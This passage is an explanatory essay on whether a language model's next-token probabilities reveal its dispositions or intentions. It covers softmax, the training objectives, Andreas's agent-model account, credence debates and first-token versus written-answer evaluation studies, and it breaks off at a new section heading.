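# Can a next-token distribution be read as what a language model intends to say?

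## What does a language model compute at one position, and what do people read into it?

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a program repeatedly, adding one small piece of text each time. Researchers can often see the probabilities, and many treat them as a sign of which answer the model favours, what opinion it holds, or whether it will refuse a request. In everyday talk, people go further and take the most likely next word to be what the model "wants to say". Whether the probabilities support any of these interpretations depends on what they represent and where they come from.

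### From text to a row of probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size as 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). Most common English words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A probability for the next token may therefore be a probability for a fragment of a word.

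The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to it, so a token's hidden state near the top of the stack contains a lot of information about the surrounding text that the token alone did not.

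Attention is the part of a layer that brings this information in from other positions. In the textbook's simplified version, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including that position, $a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j$, where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger the better $x_j$ matches $x_i$. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" means the chicken if the next words are "was too tired" and the road if they are "was too wide". The words up to "it" don't settle which is meant, and Jurafsky and Martin remark that the hidden state there might have aspects of both.

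Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so adding a token to the end of a text doesn't change the hidden states before it. When the model processes the fortieth token, attention at every layer can draw on the vectors that entered that layer at the previous thirty-nine positions. The only hidden state attention can't draw on at those positions is the final layer's output, because no later layer takes it as input.

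Suppose that two candidate words had nearly equal probabilities at some position and the program chose one of them. The hidden states at that position were computed before the choice and may hold traces of the other candidate, and the computation at every later position can use them. The hidden states therefore carry information from one step to the next alongside the written words, but they are determined entirely by the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the text so far.

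At the top of the stack, one last matrix turns the final hidden state into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of the textbook, work through an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "all" $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as probable, and adding ten to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. Since $e^{u}$ is never zero,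 every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, even if it would be an absurd continuation.

The full row of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The model computes one at every position of the text it reads, including positions where the text already contains the next token. When Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, this point caused so much confusion that discussing it took up much of the session. Only the distribution at the last position matters for writing new text.

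### One token at a time

A separate step picks a token from the distribution, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, which gives a new distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" has a probability of .77 after "all" is added to "So long and thanks for". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?", where one draw may give "David" and a second, made with "David" now in the text, may give "Fincher".

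The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply before number $t$. In the toy example "all the" has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Such products shrink fast. Keeling and Street take fifty words at .8 each and arrive at about 0.000014 for the sequence, which is why software usually reports logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. Logprobs add up where probabilities multiply, and the fifty words come to a manageable −11.2.

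*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) defines a next-token probability as one factor in the product that gives the probability of a whole reply. The probability of a first token is the total probability of all the replies that begin with it. If "I" has a probability of .9 at the start of a reply, that .9 includes the probabilities of both "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that", but it doesn't show how much belongs to each.

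This arithmetic is the same for base models and post-trained models, which the rest of the discussion has to distinguish. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text, most of it from the web. They turn it into a post-trained model by training it further on sample answers, on preferences between answers and, more recently, on rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.

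### Three readings of the same number

The most cautious reading treats the distribution as continuation statistics, which describe only how texts like this one tend to continue. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this reading, defines a large language model as a language together with a probability measure on it, and concludes that high probability means typical, not correct. For example, Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. This tendency reflects a habit of writers and is no reason to think the model prefers green bananas.

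"Texts like this one" has to be interpreted broadly, however. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) set models tasks in invented languages, one of which has no pronouns, puts the verb last and marks the past tense with "-qw". It then checked eight training corpora and found that simple counts of word sequences would mostly not have ranked any token of the right continuation first. If a model gets such a continuation right, it has not looked it up, and the new text must resemble the old ones in a more abstract way than by sharing phrases.

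On another reading, the distribution shows a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile before anyone drops it. Suppose someone asks a post-trained model for a phishing email, and the model assigns a high probability to the opening "I can't". On this reading, the high probability means that the model tends to refuse requests of this kind. A tendency may not show itself on a given occasion, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of how a small model declines questions it cannot answer, treats a refusal opening as "a propensity, not a guarantee".

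The boldest reading is that the distribution reveals an intention, a state that commits its holder to a course of action and guides the steps towards it. What such a state requires is a philosophical question, but Wagner and Abend give a usable short version. They describe the writer of a text in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, where intentions are specific plans for actions. For example, a user might submit a business plan for a verdict, see that the most likely first token is "Unfortunately", and conclude that the model means to reject the plan.

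The readings lead to different predictions in this case. If the number reflects continuation statistics, it should rise when the text looks like a rejection letter and fall when it looks like a pitch to investors, even if the plan is the same. A disposition to reject such plans should persist when the wording and layout change, and it should produce a high rate of rejections over many complete replies. It also belongs to the particular system, so another model with different post-training might lack it.

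An intention requires more than either. Some state inside the model must already represent the rejection before the first word appears, and that state must help produce both "Unfortunately" and the sentences after it. A model that intends to reject the plan should also still reject it if someone forces the reply to begin with "Certainly", perhaps by continuing with "Certainly an original idea, but". We would have no reason to expect this if the model only had a habit of opening with "Unfortunately".

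The line between disposition and intention is less sharp than this suggests, because a strong enough tendency to reject would also produce the detour. Distinguishing the two would take evidence about the internal state. Some of the readings are also compatible. A base model plausibly has a disposition to continue texts the way such texts usually go, and if so, the cautious reading and the middle one are both true of it.

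### Where people rely on these readings

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar case. MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. A common way to score it is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", without letting the model write anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret their free text, so ranking the options made sense. The practice carried over to post-trained models, where *My Answer is C* (2024) found that it badly misrepresents the answers they write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen, in which a reply starts with the token "A" and continues "possible answer could be C".

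Some researchers score the whole text of each option instead. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) takes the average logprob over the tokens of an option,

$$s_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t=1}^{n_m} \log p(y_{m,t} \mid x_m, y_{m,<t})$$

and counts the option with the highest score as the model's prediction. (The average matters because a plain product would punish long options for being long.) This uses every factor in the chain and not just one. But the examiner wrote the options, and a model may rate one of them above the others while being most unlikely to produce any of them unprompted.

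Surveys of models' opinions use a similar method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) calls it standard practice to read the next-token probabilities of the answer options as a distribution of opinion, but warns that this distribution is usually much sharper than the spread of opinion among people. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) takes the logprobs of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Where logprobs are unavailable, it samples ten answers and counts them. Access to logprobs varies by model. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.5 offered nothing comparable.

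The rescaling hides how much probability the five digits had in total. They can yield the same distribution of opinion whether they shared 95% of the probability or 5%, although at 5% the model would nearly always have written something else.

Keeling and Street raise a related objection to asking a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and taking the probability of "Yes" as its degree of confidence. "Sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, so their probabilities ought to count too. Adding them still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing by the total for all the yes-words and no-words excludes "triangle", but it also excludes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the question. There is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one figure. Rewording the question can also change the numbers.

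In their view, the problem arises because the probabilities are for tokens, whereas confidence is in propositions. Token probabilities differ from intentions in a similar way, because a speaker intends to do something, such as turn down a plan, and could begin with many different words.

The practice looks most reasonable for refusal, because people usually claim only that the model is disposed to refuse. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a measure from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who add up the probabilities of a list of refusal openings at the first position. This takes one run of the model and no finished reply. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the logprob of the opening "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and compares it with labelled replies to 11,000 prompts. About 88% of the refusals begin this way. On a balanced sample, the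 score reached an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a shortcut that looks at three tokens, though it ranks about one pair in four incorrectly.

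## Is the distribution a forecast of text or a choice of what to say?

How much we can learn about a model's attitudes or behaviour from its next-token probabilities depends on its training, because each stage pushes those probabilities towards a different target.

### What each stage of training aims at

Pretraining runs the model over existing text and, at every position, charges it a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Suppose that phrases of a certain kind continue with "is" 60% of the time and with "was" 40% of the time. A model that gives "is" a probability of .7 has an average loss of

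$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, its minimum. Assigning "is" a probability of 1 would make the loss infinite the first time "was" appeared. The model therefore does best by matching the frequency, so after pretraining the probability is an estimate of how often a token comes next in text of this kind.

Supervised tuning keeps the pretraining loss but trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Wagner and Abend point out that a collection of only helpful responses need not have the same distribution as the web. If 90% of the sample answers to questions about chest pain begin by telling the reader to see a doctor, the tuned model should begin that way about 90% of the time, even if web pages rarely do. The model's distribution is still a forecast, but of what the people who wrote the sample answers would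 say.

In reward training, by contrast, the model writes whole replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe that this treats the model as a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. If only two replies are possible, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the better one has probability $p$, the expected reward is $0.9 + 0.1p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Maximizing the reward therefore gives the slightly better reply all the probability and the other none, though people may write the other half the time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

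In practice developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. With it, the best achievable distribution over replies $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Say the original model rejects a business plan with probability .2 and praises it with probability .8, and the reward is 1 for rejecting and 0 for praising. At $\beta = 1$ the probability of rejection rises to about .40, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to .9998. The .40 is neither the frequency of rejections in any body of text nor a measure of how good a rejection is, because it blends the two.

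In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) work out some odd properties of the blend. They give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the odds of a reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But if two replies earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the original model. Equal rewards are common in training on problems with checkable solutions, where every correct answer gets full marks. A chatbot may therefore be three times as likely to use one correct wording as another only because writers on the web are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the pressure towards a single outcome comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty only opposes it.

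A reward-trained model may still be forecasting text rather than choosing what to say, because the formula for $\pi^*$ also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that such a model predicts how a text would continue given that it earns a high reward. Under this hypothesis, leaving out the penalty amounts to an infinitely strong update. In practice, according to the same paper, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping the training early, so real models may not follow the formula closely.

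Both descriptions fit the same optimum, so we can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. We can check a forecast of ordinary text against text that already exists, but there is no existing body of "text that this reward system would score highly". We can assess that forecast only by scoring the replies, which is also how we would assess a choice.

Experiments confirm that the stages differ. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, two older families of open models, before and after training on human preferences. The post-trained models were worse at predicting text in nine collections, and further training on those collections didn't close the gap. On their own replies, though, they were far more certain than the base models. A predictor conditioned on high reward would also do badly on unselected web pages, so most of this result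 fits either description. That explanation works less well for conversations with chat assistants, where the post-trained models were also worse even though such text is much closer to what they learned to produce.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. They put questions to models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, drew 50 replies to each, and grouped replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where that share is 70%. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while post-trained models were often overconfident.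 The base version of Mistral-7B and a version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences.

The pretraining loss explains this pattern. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but they are right 60% of the time, lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the cross-entropy, so pretraining should already have done it. Nothing in reward training corrects the probabilities in the same way. But to make all the "Paris" replies a little less likely, the model needs some information, before the first token, about how likely it is to end up at Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated when they could easily be trained to estimate this likelihood in advance. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, the estimate was hard to obtain and the models were poorly calibrated.

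### One coin, three tasks

Wagner and Abend separate three tasks that produce probabilities over the same words. The goal of distribution estimation is to reproduce the frequencies in a data source, while the goal of response prediction is to return the single best output. In what they call second-order prediction, the model states the probabilities explicitly in its text. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, say one that lands heads 60% of the time.

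A model estimating a distribution might continue the sentence "I tossed the coin and it landed on". The ideal probability of "heads" is the share of such sentences that writers complete with "heads". This share would match the coin's .6 chance of landing heads only if the texts faithfully reported tosses of this coin. But writers have their own habits, and Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

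Now suppose a user describes the coin and asks the model to predict the next toss. Answering "heads" every time is right in 60% of cases. Answering "heads" with probability .6 and "tails" with probability .4 is right in only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of cases. To maximize accuracy, the model should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, even though it may have good information that the coin lands tails 40% of the time.

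If the user asks for the chance of heads instead, the accurate reply is "60%". The token "60" may then have a probability close to 1, and the figure the user wants is in the text rather than the distribution. The model can be both accurate and candid, because stating the probability is the correct answer. Wagner and Abend recommend this method, though they concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They attribute this to a lack of knowledge or reasoning that better models could overcome.

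The same confusion can arise in grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, as long as "are" is the most common continuation. A 2023 paper by Hu and Levy argued that an ideal model would give identical distributions in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that the two prompts set different tasks, so a difference between the distributions is not a defect. They apply the same argument to overconfidence, calling it a category error to expect the probability of a best guess to equal the chance that the guess is right.

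They also suggest that phrasing a prompt as a question may be enough to switch a model from estimation to prediction. The calibration experiments are evidence against a strong version of this claim. Nakkiran and colleagues always gave the models questions, preceded by five worked examples, and the base models still spread their answers in proportion to how often they were right. Training therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the prompt was a question.

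A spread of answers can also come from disagreement among people. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in line with a survey, replying that it is round 80% of the time, that it is flat 10% of the time and that it is unsure 10% of the time. The model would then confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Each reply expresses the view of one member of a population. The percentages describe how common each view is in that population, and need not match any one writer's degree of certainty.

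### Whose aims does the model represent?

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) develops this idea into an account of how intentions could enter a system trained only on text. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write words to carry it out. A training corpus is a sample of those words from many writers, and a language model approximates their overall distribution. The intentions aren't in the data, but a model that can infer what sort of person is writing will predict the next word better. For example, it can better predict what follows "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" if it can infer what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say.

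Andreas tested this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. The network then generated articles, of which 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

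The last result matters most because it shows that the representation of the author influenced the text. Andreas cites similar evidence from an earlier network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas argues from this evidence that such representations relate to the generated text in the same way that a writer's intentions relate to what the writer writes.

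This claim is about intentions in the model that belong to the writers it imitates. Andreas says the toy network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another from one sample to the next. The network also doesn't begin an article committed to a set of beliefs, as a human author would. Its first few statements are drawn at random, and they help determine which author the rest of the article will resemble.

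The account amounts to treating the distribution as a mixture. If $c$ is the text so far, $w$ the next token and $z$ a possible writer or aim, then

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(w \mid c, z)$$

The next-token distribution is an average of the distributions for each kind of writer who might be writing, weighted by how likely each kind is given the text so far. Suppose the text is a business plan followed by a request for a verdict, and two kinds of assessor are equally likely to be answering. One always rejects such plans and begins with "Unfortunately", while the other always accepts them and begins with "Congratulations". The probability of "Unfortunately" is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$.

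Suppose instead that there is only one kind of assessor, who has no view of the plan and tosses a fair coin. The probability is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The two situations give the same distribution, though only in the first has every possible writer made up their mind. Reading the rest of the letter wouldn't distinguish them either, because the coin-tosser will also write a consistent letter once the coin has landed. We would need two independent verdicts on the same plan from the same assessor to tell the situations apart.

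| | Both reject | Both accept | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decided kinds of assessor, 50% each | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| One undecided assessor | .25 | .25 | .50 |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs of this sort to test whether a model predicts a probability of .5 because the outcome is random or because the model lacks some knowledge. They train the model to predict two independent answers to the same question and give it one answer while it predicts the other. If having the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model was missing knowledge that the first answer supplied. Ordinary language-model training doesn't provide such pairs, and a single next-token distribution doesn't distinguish randomness from missing knowledge.

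The mixture also explains how a probability can change while each imagined assessor remains as decided as before. If the business plan contains a phrase that is four times as common in plans sent to strict assessors, the weights shift from .5 each to .8 for the strict assessor and .2 for the other, and the probability of "Unfortunately" rises to .8. Some researchers describe a model in this position as holding several roles at once.

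Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, proves a version of the claim that a clear enough prompt shrinks the mixture to a single term. The proof assumes that every message expresses one definite intention and that the model has learned the true distribution of language from unlimited text. If a reader could recover the intention behind a prompt with a chance of error of at most $\varepsilon$, the model's probability for any reply lies within $\varepsilon$ of what it would be given the true intention. But this is the intention behind the prompt, and it may not determine what the reply says. For example, a user who asks for a verdict on a business plan has a clear intention that leaves the verdict open.

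Reward training doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the reward is 1 higher for rejecting the plan than for accepting it, and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of rejection grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from .5 to .88. The result is the same whether the original .5 came from two decided assessors or one undecided one, because the formula for $\pi^*$ uses the probabilities of replies and has no term for their writers. The .88 is good evidence of a disposition, because it is this trained system's own probability of rejecting the plan. Calling the system a policy adds little to that evidence, since a policy in the technical sense is any rule that maps situations to actions, including a thermostat's.

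### From degrees of belief to intentions

Philosophers have examined a related question more closely: whether a model's probabilities reveal how strongly it believes something. Keeling and Street distinguish three ways researchers attribute degrees of belief, or credences, to a model. Researchers may ask it for a figure ("How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?"). They may ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that 95 identical answers out of 100 suggest a confidence of about 95%. Or they may read off the probability of a token such as "True".

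Keeling and Street argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. These researchers say, for instance, that they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they distinguish this from imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unsettled that models have credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might best explain how a model can find its way around a simulated space from text commands, but so might statistical patterns in language. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to detect them.

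In some experiments on whether language models have beliefs, a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states) predicts better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that the information functions as a belief or that any such belief comes in degrees. A system with desires that happened to correlate with the truth would pass the same test.

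Besides the many ways of saying yes, Keeling and Street raise the problem that token probabilities depend on settings the user controls. If "Yes" has a probability of .6 and "No" has .4, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to .69 and .31, and raising it to 2 changes them to .55 and .45. A model's belief shouldn't change with a setting that someone else chooses. They think this problem can be solved by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. But they still lack an account of the mechanism by which a credence would reliably show up in the model's answers. For example, a model might have a credence of exactly .6 that a biased coin will land heads and, because it is giving its best guess, write "heads" with probability 1.

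Several of these doubts also apply to intentions. If a model intends to reject a business plan, that intention shouldn't depend on the sampling temperature or on whether the user asks "Is this plan any good?" or "What do you think of this plan?". There is also the question of whether the model has intentions at all, and probes have the same limitation here. A classifier that predicts a rejection from the hidden states would show that they contain information about the rejection, but not that the model uses this information to guide its reply.

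A credence of .6 is an ordinary state of mind, and a number between 0 and 1 is the right sort of measure for it, but there is no equally ordinary state of intending to reject a plan to degree .6. The number might instead describe a person who is undecided, or one who has decided to let a weighted coin settle it. It might also be an observer's estimate of the chance that the person has already decided to reject the plan. A probability of .6 on "Unfortunately" is compatible with all three, and finding the best temperature or listing every synonym wouldn't show which is right.

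The case for attributing intentions is stronger in one respect than the case for attributing credences. Keeling and Street lack a mechanism that links a credence to the model's answers, whereas a token's probability at temperature 1 is the chance that the program will write that token. But an intention also has to shape the sentences that follow, and once the program has drawn a token, that token's probability plays no further part in the computation.

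## Does the likeliest first token reveal the answer?

The first token of a reply is the easiest to inspect, because its distribution is available before the model has written anything. Treating the most likely first token as the answer assumes that each answer usually starts with one particular token and that no other answer starts with the same one, but either assumption can be false.

### Many openings for one answer

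Suppose a user asks a post-trained model "Is a tomato a fruit?". The figures in this table are invented. The third column gives the share of replies with that opening that go on to say a tomato is a fruit. The last column is the product of the previous two.

| First token | Probability | Share calling it a fruit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | .45 | 1.00 | .45 |
| "A" | .25 | .96 | .24 |
| "Botanically" | .20 | 1.00 | .20 |
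| "No" | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | .05 | .60 | .03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | .92 |

The calculation sums over every possible first token $v$:

$$P(\text{fruit}) = \sum_v P(v)\,P(\text{fruit} \mid v)$$

The model calls a tomato a fruit in 92% of its replies, but every possible first token has a probability below 50%. "Yes" has a probability of 45% as the first token, so reading that as the chance of the answer would understate it by about half.

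In this case the likeliest token at least points to the right answer. Suppose instead that the model usually answers in full sentences, so that "A" has a probability of .68, "Yes" has .02 and the other figures stay the same. About 90% of the replies still say that a tomato is a fruit. But a researcher who compared only "Yes" with "No" would find "No" more likely, at .05 to .02, and record the opposite answer.

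Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different strings that express the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an answer with many wordings can lose to one with few. In one of their examples, a model must choose what a human should use to submerge himself in water from "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" loses probability to "Bathtub", which is also a good answer and a more common word but isn't on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly rated "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but rated "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

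Their remedy is to divide the probability of an option $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{generic}})}$$

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a passage.

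Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can't change the result. Let $M$ be the total probability of the listed options, $\hat{y}$ the likeliest option and $y_2$ the runner-up. The choice is safe if

$$1 - M < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35, which leaves .10 for everything else. Even if all of that .10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be .45, still less than .55. The same reasoning doesn't settle the tomato question, where "Yes" leads "No" by .40 but other first tokens have .50. Based on those two probabilities alone, most replies could still amount to a no.

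Researchers can reduce the competition by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. With two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices that instruction-tuned models made on three tests. But moving probability onto the options didn't always improve the choices. Some base models, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT, became much less accurate when the prompt listed the options.

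The direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express an answer, as the tomato table does. Wagner and Abend describe this sum as semantic probability and note that it is hard to extend to realistic replies, which may make several claims at once. "Botanically it's a fruit, but cooks treat it as a vegetable" counts as "fruit" in the table, though a strict judge might put it in its own category. The .92 therefore depends on the rule for sorting replies as well as on the model.

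### One opening for two answers

Now suppose a user asks whether a town should close its high street to cars, and the first token is "I" with a probability of .97 (also an invented number, like the others here). Half of the replies that start this way continue "I support" and half continue "I oppose". The remaining 3% of replies are also evenly split between the two opinions. The first token is almost certain, but each opinion has a probability of one half. The second token would reveal the opinion here, but if both kinds of reply began "I think the town should", even the fifth token would not.

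In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) examined the words with which models open worked solutions to mathematics problems, usually ones such as "First", "Let" or "To". On a set of grade-school problems, the most likely opening of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average probability of .653, while the twentieth had about .000013, which is some 50,000 times lower. Kim and No forced the model to start with each of these openings and then let it finish normally. Solutions with the top opening were correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the twentieth.

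Reward training can make an opening more certain without making the answer more certain. In the common method that Kim and No studied, every token of a successful solution receives the same credit, even if the opening contributed nothing to the success. The most likely opening appears in the most successful solutions, so it receives the most credit, and its probability rose steadily during training. They also found that the post-trained version of Gemma4-31B concentrated its probability on a single opening, though the others led to correct answers almost as often. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its rarer openings were less successful. Kim and No caution that this comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the difference.

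These results count against the general claim in *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) that a sharp peak in the first-token distribution means the model has formed a clear decision (the "First-Token Confidence Hypothesis"). A peak on "Canberra" might well mean that, but a peak on "To" or "I" shows only how the model is likely to start its response. The model could have decided on any answer, or not decided at all.

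### First tokens compared with written answers

*My Answer is C* (2024), the best-known measurement of the gap, compared two ways of finding out which option a model chooses in a multiple-choice question. One takes the option letter with the highest probability at the first position. The other lets the model write its reply and uses a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose. The classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time. Six post-trained models, three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from the Mistral family, answered MMLU questions and 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. Each question was repeated ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

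On the opinion questions, the first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch, but a considerable share remained without them. On MMLU, the smaller model scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer, so the first-token method understated its performance. The gap was smaller for the larger model, which scored 53.9% and 55.6%.

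Stricter instructions, such as a request to start with a single letter, usually reduced the disagreement between the first token and the written answer. Showing the model a sample of the format often increased it. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token method then selected "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. The high probability of "C" came mostly from copying the sample's layout, which fits the view that the distribution describes likely continuations much better than the view that the model favoured "C" as an answer.

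*Look at the Text* measures how stable first-token and written answers are under irrelevant changes to the question, such as typing errors and a new order of options. When the options were shuffled, Llama-2-7B's answers had an entropy of 1.04 bits by first token and 0.68 by written answer (zero would mean the same answer every time). For Gemma-7B the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral-7B, where the methods disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, both were 0.52. The written answer was thus more stable in the two models for which the methods disagreed more often, as we would expect if it, rather than the first token, were closer to a disposition of the model.

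In the same experiments, the first token and the written answer differed partly because of formatting. Gemma usually began its replies by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 began with a space, so the letter came after the scored position. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the results slightly more stable, but the written answers were still more stable. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer.

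### Tests on newer models

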